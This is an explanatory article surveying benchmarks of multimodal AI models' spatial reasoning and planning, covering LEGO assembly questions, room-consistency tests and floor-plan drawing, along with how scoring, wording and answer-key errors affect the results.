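# How well multimodal AI agents plan in three dimensions, and where they fail at assembly and construction

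## What spatial planning is and how it is tested

Spatial planning is choosing where things go, and in what order, to reach a goal in space, as people do when laying bricks or packing a car boot. AI researchers took up the subject once they had multimodal models, which are language models that take images (and sometimes video) as well as text. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models now serve as task planners in robotic systems, where the model itself writes out the distances and turning angles. If the model puts a load-bearing support one brick-width off, the structure can collapse, and no lower-level controller will prevent this. When Wei, Lin and colleagues published their *MineAnyBuild* test in 2025, they defined spatial planning as understanding and planning how objects are arranged in space, and described it as unexplored.

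### What the model receives

Before a multimodal model processes an image, software cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a smaller network converts that list into the format the model uses for pieces of text. The converted patches, or visual tokens, join the text tokens in a single sequence. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes this process and adds that position codes roughly preserve the two-dimensional layout of the patches. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with these parts, whose smaller network also combines each two-by-two group of encoded features into one token.

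Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Both companies shrink pictures that exceed a size limit. Recent Claude models reduce a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, so a 20-pixel gap between two machine parts shrinks to about 13 pixels, less than half the width of a patch.

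This input contains no depth measurements. It also lacks metadata, such as the focal length that a camera may have stored with the photograph. The model has to infer depth from perspective, overlap, shadows and the usual sizes of objects. Recovering actual positions, sizes and orientations in this way is called 3D grounding. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn customers about limitations in the simpler task of locating objects in the flat image. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate, and OpenAI gives locating chess pieces as an example of a task that is difficult for its models.

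A model on its own answers once, while an agent is a model run in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action or a tool call, and sees the result. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat this loop as the defining property of an agent. They also argue that the surrounding software, or harness, determines what the model sees, which actions it may take, what it can store and how errors are detected, so a test score reflects the model and the harness together. *From Perception to Action* (2026) makes a similar distinction between model and agent: perception identifies what is present and where it is, but a model without planning, memory and action can only observe.

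*SpatialProbe* (2026) uses a simple version of the loop. Each turn, the agent gets one image from a fixed camera. It can pick up an object, move it 5 to 40 centimetres in one of six directions, rotate it by a set angle or put it down. A simulated robot arm carries out the command, but if the action would cause a collision, nothing moves. The software that contains all this, including the tools, rules and feedback, is called the environment.

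### Writing down a position

The simplest way to record a position is with coordinates, three numbers measured from an agreed origin along three axes. The directions of the axes must also be agreed, since the camera's left may be the robot's forward. To make them clear, *SpatialProbe* states the positive direction of each axis in the prompt and draws an icon of the axes on the image.

A voxel grid divides space into equal cubes, each empty or filled with a type of block. Software can easily mark an answer by comparing two grids cell by cell. But a grid only allows whole steps and right angles, and the list of cells gets long quickly, since a grid with ten cells on each side has a thousand entries.

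To place a tilted axle or twist a bar through a hole, the agent needs the object's pose, which is its position and orientation. In three dimensions, a pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so engineers say the object has six degrees of freedom.

### Five blocks on a table

An example uses five coloured cubes of equal size on a table. The x coordinate increases to the right, y away from the viewer and z upwards. A camera stands in front of the table, slightly raised.

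| Block | Position (x, y, z) | Stands on | Seen from the front | Seen from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1, 1) | table | yes | no |
| White | (2, 1, 1) | table | yes | yes |
| Green | (2, 1, 2) | white | yes | yes |
| Yellow | (1, 2, 1) | table | no | yes |
| Blue | (1, 2, 2) | yellow | yes | yes |

Spatial understanding means working out where objects are from what is visible in a picture. For example, a picture might show a red block to the left of a white one, a green block on the white one, and nothing on top of the red one, so the blue block must be further back.

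Spatial reasoning also involves working out what the picture does not directly show. Only four blocks are visible, but the blue block cannot hang in the air, so a fifth block must be under it, hidden behind the red one. When the arrangement is viewed from the right-hand side, a block at (x, y, z) has coordinates (y, 3 − x, z) for the new viewer. The yellow block comes into view, and the red block is hidden behind the white one.

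Spatial planning is working out how to build a structure from loose parts, including the order in which to place them. Five blocks, for example, can be placed in 120 different orders. If green must come after white and blue after yellow to keep any block from floating, each condition rules out half of the orders, leaving 30. Suppose the gripper can also only push blocks in from the front. Yellow must then go in before red blocks its path, which leaves 20 orders. These conditions come from gravity and the gripper, and a picture of the finished stack doesn't show them. Even this is an easy case, because the positions are given. With an instruction such as "build a bridge", the planner must choose the positions too.

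Researchers disagree on how to classify spatial abilities. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four levels (perception, mental mapping, mental simulation and agentic competence) and puts the planning of steps under mental simulation, next to reasoning about how shapes interlock. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) has a level called spatial reasoning but puts path planning one level higher, under interaction with the world. Liu (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorts tests by how complex the reasoning is, arguing that input format (text, image or video) does not by itself determine spatial ability. Two tests of "spatial reasoning" may therefore have little in common.

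### Mental rotation

Several of the tests borrow a task from psychology. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each and asked whether the two objects in each pair had the same shape. Each object was made of ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape but their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The mirror images were meant to keep subjects from answering by spotting a distinctive feature instead of mentally rotating the object.

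For pairs of the same shape, a correct answer took about one second when the two objects had the same orientation. The time rose linearly with the angle between them, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. This is roughly 60 degrees per second on average. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing in the plane of the page. Of all answers, 3.2% were wrong. The subjects said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

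The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* recounts a long dispute over whether they really did so. The psychologists Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and argued that larger angles simply required more glances between the two pictures. Most of the later experiments by Shepard and his students did not show two pictures side by side, so that explanation could not apply to them, but response times still grew with the angle.

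Response times suggested that people were mentally rotating the shapes. Tests of AI models typically keep the cube shapes and their mirror images but count correct answers instead of measuring time. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell a shape from its mirror image, but not that it does so by rotation. It could instead list the cubes and compare the bends one by one. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because the model may have misread the drawing before it tried to rotate anything.

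### Four kinds of test

The least demanding kind of test is question answering. The tester shows a picture of the five blocks and asks which one stands behind the red one, usually with a few options to choose from. In Xiao and colleagues' test, multiple choice accounts for about 71% of the scoring. Such questions are easy to mark, and a narrow question can isolate a single skill. But picking a workable building order from four options is much easier than coming up with one. Shi and colleagues add that a model answering questions never moves the camera to see behind something, and its wrong answers never lead to a collision or collapse.

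When the model has to write a complete plan, it has no answer options to choose from. It specifies every block in a list of positions or a voxel grid, and software then builds the result. Wei and colleagues chose this format because they saw a gap between understanding space in the abstract and carrying out a task in it. A plan that works is good evidence that the model kept a whole structure consistent. However, the model can't see the structure as it writes the plan. If it puts the bottom layer one cell too far to the left, everything above may miss its support, and the model gets no feedback to correct the error. A model that swaps rows and columns will also fail, even if its design is otherwise correct.

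Building with tools and feedback lets an agent notice its mistakes. If it places the blue block with nothing underneath, it receives an error message and can then fetch the yellow one. This kind of test shows whether an agent can correct its mistakes and keep making progress on a long task. It may show very little about visual perception, since the feedback often contains exact positions that a model could use without looking at any picture. Shi and colleagues make this objection to many robot-arm tests, in which an external detector supplies the coordinates and a motion planner finds a collision-free path.

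The most demanding kind of test requires the agent to act in a closed loop from images alone. Each action changes the scene, and the agent sees the result before it acts again. Building with tools is often a closed loop too, but here the agent must work out from pictures where everything is. *SpatialProbe* is a simple example with one fixed camera. The agents that Shi and colleagues test must steer the camera themselves, read distances off rulers in the scene and move parts without a motion planner. Success shows that an agent can see, reason, plan and move accurately all at once, but a failure on its own doesn't show which of those abilities was lacking. These tests also tend to be small. Shi and colleagues have 108 tasks, while the question-answering tests they compare theirs with have between 1,100 and 5,060 questions.

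A test's label does not reliably show what kind of test it is. For example, Xiao and colleagues include under agentic competence some tasks in which the model is shown a recorded video and picks actions from a list. These tasks are question answering, because the model's choice does not change the recording.

### Scoring

The success rate is the share of tasks solved completely, so a bridge with one brick missing scores the same as an empty table. Some testers therefore add a graded score. Shi and colleagues give a solved task between 40 and 100 points, with deductions for surplus moves, collisions and turns, and an unsolved task up to 35 points for progress. A score of 60 on such a scale does not mean that 60% of tasks were solved. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Anthropic advises testing agents on each task several times.

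Chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 25% with four options and 50% when the choice is between "same" and "mirror image". Someone who stacked the five blocks in random order, lowering each into its proper place from above, would also avoid a floating block 25% of the time. For agents, testers can measure chance level by running a program that picks at random among the permitted actions.

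Researchers can give people the same tasks for comparison, but the results depend on which people they test and how much practice those people get. Shepard and Metzler's subjects were right 96.8% of the time, but they took part in eight to ten one-hour sessions.

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's output. Wei and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge because a request for a building has no single correct answer. But the judge is also a multimodal model, so it may misread a structure in the same way as the model it is scoring.

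In a simulator check, software calculates whether parts collide and whether a structure stands. Shi and colleagues move each moving part in steps of at most half a degree or a twentieth of a stud (the spacing of the brick grid) and stop it at the first contact. A simulator check gives the same result every time, but it only covers the physics programmed into it. For example, a check that only requires every block to have something beneath it will pass a tower that would topple.

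An ablation repeats a test with one input or tool removed to see how much it mattered. If the success rate hardly changes when the testers remove the images, the agent was relying on the text. Shi and colleagues make this criticism of tests set in simulated households. They also test the agent with extra help, to distinguish faults in planning from faults in seeing. In one condition it gets a correct plan, and in another it gets the plan and exact positions at every turn.

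## LEGO-Puzzles: answering questions about assembly steps

LEGO building instructions show which piece goes where and in what order, so a tester can turn them into questions with known answers. *LEGO-Puzzles* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 407 sets of instructions from the internet. The test, released in March 2025, has about 1,100 questions, with 100 of each of 11 kinds. *BrickBench* (2026), a newer test of LEGO design, cites it as a 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision paper. The current version has results for 29 multimodal models.

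Software drew every stage of each build from the same camera position. Tang and colleagues left out very small builds, which have too few steps, and very large ones, where one added piece hardly changes the picture. The answers to questions about steps come from the step numbers in the instructions, while people supplied the answers to questions about height, contact, rotation and viewpoint. Three trained annotators then checked every question.

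### The 11 kinds of question

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The human figures come from 30 experts, who answered a sample of 20 questions of each kind.

| Kind | What the model must work out | Chance | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | which of two objects is shorter, if either | 33 | 62 | 57 | 70 |
| Adjacency | whether two objects touch | 50 | 69 | 64 | 95 |
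| Rotation | how far an object has turned | 25 | 72 | 65 | 95 |
| Multiview | how a build looks from another side | 25 | 67 | 65 | 100 |
| Rotation status | whether a piece must turn before it fits | 50 | 55 | 64 | 100 |
| Position | where the next piece attaches | 25 | 59 | 67 | 95 |
| Next step | how the build looks with the next piece on | 20 | 83 | 79 | 90 |
| Dependency | which piece leads from one stage to the next | 25 | 92 | 88 | 100 |
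| Backwards | which of four pictures is a correct stage of the target | 25 | 73 | 59 | 95 |
| Ordering | the order of four stages | 4 | 85 | 82 | 95 |
| Outlier | which of five pictures doesn't belong | 20 | 75 | 67 | 95 |
| Overall | | 27.5 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 93.6 |

In an ordering question, the model receives six pictures: the current state of a build, the target, and four stages in between, shuffled and labelled A to D. Suppose the build is a toy car that starts as a bare chassis. In picture A, the chassis has wheels, a seat and a windscreen. In B it has only wheels, in C it has everything in A plus a roof, and in D it has wheels and a seat. The target has everything in C plus headlamps. Each stage must contain all the pieces of the one before, so the answer is BDAC. Four pictures can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess has a 4.2% chance of being right. GPT-5 got 85% of the ordering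 questions right.

Tang and colleagues class ordering as multi-step reasoning, but a model can often solve such a question by counting the pieces in each picture and sorting the pictures from fewest to most. It doesn't have to work out whether one piece would block another, such as whether the seat will still go in once the windscreen is on.

GPT-5 had more trouble with two questions about how a single piece fits, which come closest to what a builder does when placing a brick. It judged correctly whether a piece must turn before it fits in 55% of cases, while the people in the sample got all of these right. GPT-5's score is too low to rule out guessing with reasonable confidence, which would take at least 59% on 100 questions with two options each. On where the next piece attaches, GPT-5 scored 59%, against 95% for people.

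The test has three levels, intended to increase in difficulty: spatial understanding (the first four rows of the table), single steps (the next four) and multiple steps (the last three). GPT-5's average instead rises from 68% to 72% to 78%, even though random guessing would score lowest on the last level. Many weaker models' scores do fall as the intended difficulty rises. For example, InternVL3-78B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), got 60% on the next-step task and 20% on the ordering task.

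On questions about height, models tend to judge by an object's position in the flat picture, where something further back can appear higher up. Of the 29 models, 21 did not convincingly beat guessing. People scored only 70%, but they scored 100% when Tang and colleagues reminded them to look carefully. The 70% in the table therefore partly reflects inattention, and the eight-point gap between people and GPT-5 understates the difference in their ability.

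In 2025, GPT-5 scored 71.8% on the same 220 questions that people answered, about 22 points below the human score. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on these questions.

### Longer sequences

A separate planning set tests how models perform as the number of steps grows. The model sees the current state and the target, plus twice as many pictures as there are steps. Half of the pictures show correct stages, and the rest contain errors, such as a piece with the wrong colour, position or orientation. The model must pick the correct pictures and put them in order. With one step, it chooses between two pictures, so chance level is 50%. With eight steps, there are 16 pictures and about 519 million possible answers.

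Tang and colleagues gave the four strongest models they tested 20 such tasks of each length. GPT-5 solved 90% of the one-step tasks and none of the eight-step tasks. The paper gives both two and three steps as the point beyond which accuracy fell below 50% for all four models. Five people solved every task, taking about 85 minutes on average for the whole set.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if any picture is wrong. A model that handled each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 43% of eight-step tasks. GPT-5 did worse than that, though longer tasks also contain more wrong pictures to avoid. A more lenient measure is the share of correct pictures a model picked, in any order. At seven and eight steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still found about 65% of them, compared with 50% for random picking.

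The mistakes are mostly in which pictures the models choose. When GPT-5 chose the right set, it nearly always put the pictures in the right order. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to models losing track of spatial changes over many steps. But their own breakdown supports a simpler explanation at least as well, that the models don't notice when a brick in one picture is in the wrong place.

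In the hardest version, the model has to draw the intermediate stages. GPT-5 and two newer Google image models, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, attempted ten tasks at each sequence length, and none completed a sequence of three or more steps. A model could fail by drawing a brick slightly off, even if it knew where the brick belonged. For single drawings, human experts gave Nano Banana Pro 2.52 out of 3 for appearance but only 1.99 for following the instruction. Tang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge, and its appearance marks for its own drawings correlated negatively with the experts' marks (−0.44).

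### Is planning weaker than perception?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, published a broader test in November 2025. They filmed 117 videos indoors and outdoors, measured distances with a laser scanner and wrote 3,193 questions of 15 types. They sort these into five levels:

- observation, such as counting objects and estimating sizes and distances
- relations, such as which object is nearer or in which direction it lies
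- symbolic reasoning, such as what a person could use an object for
- causality, or what would follow from a movement
- planning, which here means choosing a route or a command

No question involves assembling anything, so "planning" has a different meaning from the one in LEGO-Puzzles.

Twelve of the 15 models Xu and colleagues tested scored lower on planning than on observation. The averages over all 15 were 35 for planning and 43 for observation. Xu and colleagues conclude that models perceive well but plan poorly. However, the three exceptions had the highest overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, scored 74.1 on planning and 55.6 on observation. The other two are small models trained specially on spatial tasks.

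The two levels also use different scoring. Planning questions are multiple choice, and random guessing earns about 25. Observation questions ask for numbers, and closer estimates score higher. An answer earns 10 points for each of ten error limits it stays within, from 50% down to 5%. An estimate of 5.9 metres for a distance of 5 metres is 18% off, so it stays within seven of the limits and scores 70. Few people can judge distances to within 5%, and the human participants scored 78 on observation but 100 on planning. Scores on the two levels are therefore not directly comparable.

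The lowest planning scores also may not measure planning ability. GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5, scored 24 on planning, about the same as guessing, and 15 on relations, well below guessing. After Xu and colleagues showed it one solved example of each type of question, its scores rose to 64 and 56. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, rose from 41 to 71 on planning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74 to 67. Where scores rose, the example seems to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give, since one solved route is unlikely to teach it to plan routes. Xu and colleagues instead see the results as evidence that language skills can make up for weak spatial logic.

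So *SpatialBench* is only weak evidence that planning is the weaker ability. Shi and colleagues' tests with extra help separate the two abilities more directly.

### Spatial questions without pictures

In mid-2026 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published a test for choosing language models for work in augmented reality, games and simulation. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes 80 text questions in seven categories. Ten of them come with a file that describes a 3D scene in JSON, a text format for structured data. Snap does not mention any images. If such a test used the five blocks from the earlier example, a model would receive the table of coordinates and could tell that green is above white by comparing two numbers.

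GPT-5.5 came first with 93.8% overall, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 92.5%. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on relations between objects. In LEGO-Puzzles, by comparison, GPT-5 correctly judged whether two objects touch in only 69% of cases. The missing images may explain much of this difference, but Snap's models are also newer and its questions may be easier.

Models did worst on vector methods, meaning calculations with directions, where the best models solved 7 of 12 questions. All 16 models failed a question asking for the direction to a character's left. The usual method is the cross product, which turns two directions into a third at right angles to both. On the axes of the block example, "up" times "away" gives left, but reversing the order gives right. Most models made this kind of mistake. However, the scoring program also rejected answers that lacked a required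 operation or a final answer line, so a failed question doesn't always mean that a model confused left and right.

In earlier runs on five models, increasing reasoning left three scores unchanged and lowered the other two by two points each. Snap also found that models became less reliable when the scene file was long. In one task, models had to repair a layout by moving only the objects that needed to move. Five of six failed, typically by placing something at the wrong depth or moving an object unnecessarily.

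In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) at the US Naval Research Laboratory compared pictures and text more cleanly by giving the same models both. Their test, TableTest, has 4,032 images of two everyday objects side by side on a table, and asks about left and right in eight different ways. They also tried replacing each image with two sentences stating which object was on which side. When the models had to fill in the word "left" or "right", accuracy rose from 84% with images to 100% with text for Idefics2, from 74% to 93% for Llama 3.2 and from 52% to 93% for InstructBLIP.

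All three could name at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time, so they mostly recognised what was in the picture but misjudged how the objects were arranged. They are small models, modest even by the standards of April 2025, so the results don't show how well a current model would do. They do show that a model can score highly on text, as models did in Snap's test, and do much worse on pictures of the same scene.

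### What wording does to a score

TableTest mainly tested whether models give equivalent answers to equivalent questions. With object A on the left, the three models together were right 89% of the time when asked "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?", but only 66% of the time when "left" and "right" were swapped in the question. The swap made little difference to Llama 3.2, which was 98% accurate on questions of this type. But on the same pictures, Llama 3.2 was only 26% accurate when it had to fill in both objects in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]".

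The models were also better at confirming true statements (88%) than at rejecting false ones (66%). A yes-or-no test would therefore show a smaller gap between such models and people if most of the correct answers were "yes", and a larger gap if most were "no". Awkward wording can also widen the gap, because people usually understand what the tester means and a model may not.

Wording affects comparisons between models too. In the test of rotation and folding puzzles described on Epoch AI's *spatialviz bench* page, instructions to reason step by step raised the scores of most closed models and lowered those of many open ones, so the same instruction can widen the gap between the two groups.

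### Wrong answers in the answer key

Another problem is that a model can answer some questions without seeing the pictures. For *SpatialScore*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined questions from 23 existing datasets with new ones of their own. A language model without access to the pictures answered 37% of these 63,857 questions correctly, perhaps some by luck, and they removed those. Five volunteers then went through the remaining 40,238 by hand, and the final test has 5,025.

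The volunteers found many wrong answers in the answer key. The supplement to *SpatialScore* shows six questions with wrong or ambiguous official answers, each from a different test. One asks whether a shampoo bottle would fit to the left of a toilet, and the official answer is "no". Wu and colleagues don't give an error rate, and readers can't calculate one from the drop to 5,025, because the volunteers also removed duplicates and balanced the categories.

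*From Flatland to Space* (2025) reports a manual check of 8,000 questions generated for its own test. The check took about 140 hours, and 90.1% of the questions passed. The rest had vague wording, misleading options or factual errors.

If wrong labels fall at random, they narrow the measured gap between people and models, because they lower high scores more than low ones. For example, if people would score 95% on a correctly labeled four-option test and a model 75%, mislabeling one question in ten would lower their scores to about 86% and 68%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 17.

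Labels that are consistently wrong can distort results much more. *ReVSI* (2026) corrected the labels of VSI-Bench, a widely used test with videos of rooms, and added new questions. On counting objects, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 45.6 to 65.7, while the open model Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74.0 to 46.9, so the open model went from leading by 28 points to trailing by 19. The new questions explain part of this change, because a model could score 62 on counting in the old test by always answering "2".

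People agreed with the official answer on 93.6% of the sampled LEGO-Puzzles questions. Unless they made the same mistakes as the annotators, only about 6% of those labels can be wrong, which is far too few to explain a 22-point gap. The wording of the questions could still explain some of the gap, since Tang and colleagues used only one template for each kind of question.

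## Same Space or Not and Blueprint-Bench 2: joining several views into one space

Nearly every picture in LEGO-Puzzles shows a build from the same camera position. Someone assembling a real object walks around it or turns it over, and has to combine the different views into one arrangement. Two tests from 2026 measure this ability with rooms. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores of 83.3% for people and 39.7% for the best model. But by the end of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which has agents draw floor plans from photographs.

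### Finding the view that doesn't belong

Cao and colleagues made 1,000 questions, each with four computer-generated pictures of a room. Three show the same room from different positions, and the other shows it after the software changed something in it. The model must identify the picture that is inconsistent with the rest and explain why. It can't get a better view, unlike the agents in SpaceAct, which steer the camera.

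With only two conflicting pictures, nobody could tell which one shows the altered room. The altered picture and at least two of the others must therefore contain clear evidence of the change. The remaining picture may be a distractor, an unaltered view that looks suspicious. In one question, a basketball is visible in pictures B and D but not in A or C. The spot where it should be is out of view in C, so the ball may still be there. Picture A shows that spot empty, so A is the answer.

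Reviewers checked every question three times before any model or participant took the test. In one check, someone who hadn't seen the question before solved it from the pictures alone, and the team dropped any question that proved ambiguous.

### Small shifts and turns

The table gives accuracy in per cent for each kind of change. Random guessing would score 25.

| Kind | What changes in the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Best of five other models | People |
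|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | two objects trade places | 92 | 58 | 97 |
| Detail | an object's shape, look or identity | 83 | 56 | 97 |
| Mirror | the whole room is reflected | 64 | 25 | 95 |
| Delete | an object disappears | 61 | 43 | 98 |
| Move | an object shifts | 27 | 16 | 72 |
| Rotate | an object turns by 30 to 90 degrees | 7 | 10 | 76 |
| Overall | | 40 | 24 | 83 |

A model can spot a swap without measuring anything, by noticing that a lamp now stands where a plant was. Movement and rotation are harder because moving the camera also changes where a chair appears in the picture and which way it seems to face. The model has to work out how much of the difference comes from the camera. Movement and rotation make up 60% of the questions. If all six kinds of question counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score 56% and people 89%.

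The other five models scored below chance overall, and all six did on rotation, so something in the pictures must have misled them, probably the distractors. In a pilot study with 100 questions, models that answered wrongly picked the distractor far more often than either of the other unaltered views. When Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view in four of the six kinds of question, GPT-6 Astra Pro got every swap and deletion right, and its accuracy on moves rose from below 30% to above 60%. The frontal view also added direct evidence, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the distractor.

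Simple image-matching programs, which picked the picture that looked least like the others, failed in the same way. They scored between 17% and 22%, and no more than 10% on swaps.

The pilot results also guided the design of the distractors for the final test. The questions are therefore ones that people can solve and models of 2026 tend to get wrong. They expose a real weakness, but the 43-point gap doesn't mean that models would trail people by as much on an ordinary set of room photographs.

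### Right answers with wrong reasons

Across the six models, 404 of the 1,368 right answers (29.5%) lacked a valid explanation. Some explanations described changes that hadn't happened, and others were too vague to support the answer. Ten reviewers running on Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations, but a person examined every one and made the final decision.

GPT-6 Astra Pro drops relatively little under this stricter standard, from 39.7% to 34.9%, while weaker models drop more. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on rotation, answering 33 of 346 questions correctly, but it gave a valid reason for only four of those answers.

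The human participants only picked a picture and gave no explanation, so there is no human figure to compare with the 34.9%. Some of their correct answers were presumably lucky guesses too. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 78% of the questions.

### Hints, reconstruction, camera positions and training

Cao and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 100 of the questions. In one condition, GPT-6 Astra Pro received written advice on comparing views, such as matching objects by their surroundings and checking whether a missing object ought to be visible. In another, it received the list of six possible changes, without being told which applied. In the reconstruction condition, GPT-6 Astra worked as an agent, writing and running code to build a rough 3D model of the room from the pictures.

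| Help given | Right answers | With a valid reason | Moves right (of 20) | Rotations right (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Advice | 40 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Advice, and describe the room first | 37 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| List of changes | 44 | 32 | 6 | 3 |
| Advice and list | 48 | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| 3D reconstruction | 47 | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| Advice and true camera data | 61 | 48 | 14 | 7 |

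The 24 in the top row is a poor baseline because it comes from the same results the team used to choose the questions. They picked 76 questions that the model had got wrong, 12 that it had got right for valid reasons and 12 that it had got right without valid reasons. Some of those failures and some of those successes were probably luck, so a second attempt without help might have scored differently. Comparisons among the other rows are safer because those all come from new runs.

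Camera data made the clearest difference. When the model received each camera's exact position, direction and lens settings along with the advice, it scored 21 points higher than with the advice alone. Almost half of the gain came from moved objects, where it went from 4 right answers to 14, all with valid reasons. If the model knows where each camera stood, it can work out where an unmoved chair should appear in each picture.

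The reconstruction agent had to estimate the camera positions from the pictures, and it found only 3 of the 20 moves. Together, these results suggest that models miss moved objects because they have trouble working out where a picture was taken from. The numbers are small, though, and the reconstruction condition used a different version of the model and different settings. Rotation stayed difficult even with true camera data, perhaps because the model must also judge from an object's appearance which way it faces.

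The list of changes helped mainly with mirrored rooms and deleted objects. On mirrored rooms, the model went from 2 right answers out of 15 to 10 with the list, compared with 6 when it was given the advice. It apparently hadn't considered that a whole room might be mirrored.

Training also helped. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 others set in different rooms. Accuracy rose from 22% to 33% when the training examples contained only the right answers, and to 42% when they also explained what had changed. The 33% is only slightly better than the 29% that always answering "B" would have scored on this set. Training with explanations raised accuracy on rotations to 58%, far above any of the large models not fine-tuned on this task, but left accuracy on moves at 31%.

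The trained model's answers also depended on the order of the pictures. When the testers showed each question's pictures in four different orders, the model trained on explanations was right 39% of the time on average but got only 12% of the questions right in all four. The two figures would be about the same if it had judged each room reliably, so the training improved its scores without making its judgments reliable.

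### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released the second version of Blueprint-Bench in May 2026. An agent gets about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and has to draw its floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in turn. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the first version, set strict drawing rules so that software could read the plans. Walls are black lines, doors are green, every room has a red dot in the middle, and the plan leaves out furniture and windows.

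The software starts at each red dot and fills outwards until it meets a wall, which gives the room's area. It then scans the walls for green to find which rooms each door connects. The score measures how closely the resulting network of rooms and doors matches that of the real apartment.

Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections, which is the number found in both networks divided by the number found in either. Suppose an apartment has four doors. Three lead from the hall to the living room, bedroom and bathroom, and the fourth connects the living room to the kitchen. If an agent wrongly puts the kitchen door in the hall, the two networks share three of five distinct connections, so the similarity is 0.6. The other half depends on how many doors each room has (20% of the total), how densely the rooms are connected (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors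 (5%) and the directions in which the doors lie (5%).

Andon Labs then rescales the total so that the random baseline becomes 0 and a perfect plan 1. If the baseline averaged 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.7 would become 0.5. The name "random" is slightly misleading because, in the first version, the baseline consisted of typical floor plans that AI models drew without seeing any photographs. An agent therefore gets no credit for knowing that apartments usually have one kitchen and a bathroom off the hall. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, the scoring involves no AI judge, and any result below the baseline counts as 0.

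Agents also carry a notepad from one apartment to the next, in which they can record strategies and common layouts. This tests whether an agent improves with practice, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If the 50 apartments resemble each other more than apartments in general do, an agent could use its notes to score higher without getting better at reading photographs.

In September 2025, most models scored no better than the baseline on the first Blueprint-Bench. On Blueprint-Bench 2, as of late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the three best models when the test came out in May, scored 0.362. The top score has been rising by about 0.04 a month.

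### How strong the human scores are

The human score is also 0.586, but according to a footnote on the leaderboard, it comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. If those were harder or easier than the rest, the tie could be a coincidence. The first version also used 12 apartments for its human comparison, and Petersson and colleagues describe giving the task to "a human", so the figure may come from a single person.

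That person connected the rooms correctly in every plan but lost points because the software in the first version numbers rooms by size instead of identifying which one is the kitchen. A mistake in the size order therefore makes correct connections look wrong. If the bedroom in the example above is slightly larger than the kitchen but the plan shows the reverse, the software finds only two matching connections out of six, even though every door is in the right place. That gives a similarity of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.6 for putting a door in the wrong room.

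Petersson and colleagues suspected that another scoring method would show people much further ahead. The second version's scoring probably still understates how well people do, assuming that Andon Labs rescored the same human plans, since plans with every connection right would otherwise score close to 1. Models seem to lose points for a different reason. When the second version came out, they got the number of rooms about 90% right, and the strong models differed from the weak ones in how well they worked out which rooms connect. Gemini 4 Carbon has matched one person's score, but the scoring rule penalised that person heavily, so the model may still be worse at joining rooms together.

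The human figure for Same Space or Not is stronger because it comes from ten adults who each answered 100 questions and hadn't helped design the test. They were recruited from the researchers' personal networks, so they may not be typical, and only one person answered each question. But a gap of 43 points over 1,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

With a better human comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon might be some way behind people instead of level with them. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-6 Astra reaches 85% of the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 while its Pro version reaches less than half on Cao and colleagues' test. All six models that Cao and colleagues tested are also on the Blueprint-Bench 2 leaderboard, although they tested the Pro versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

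| Model | Same Space or Not (%) | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.2 | 0.336 |
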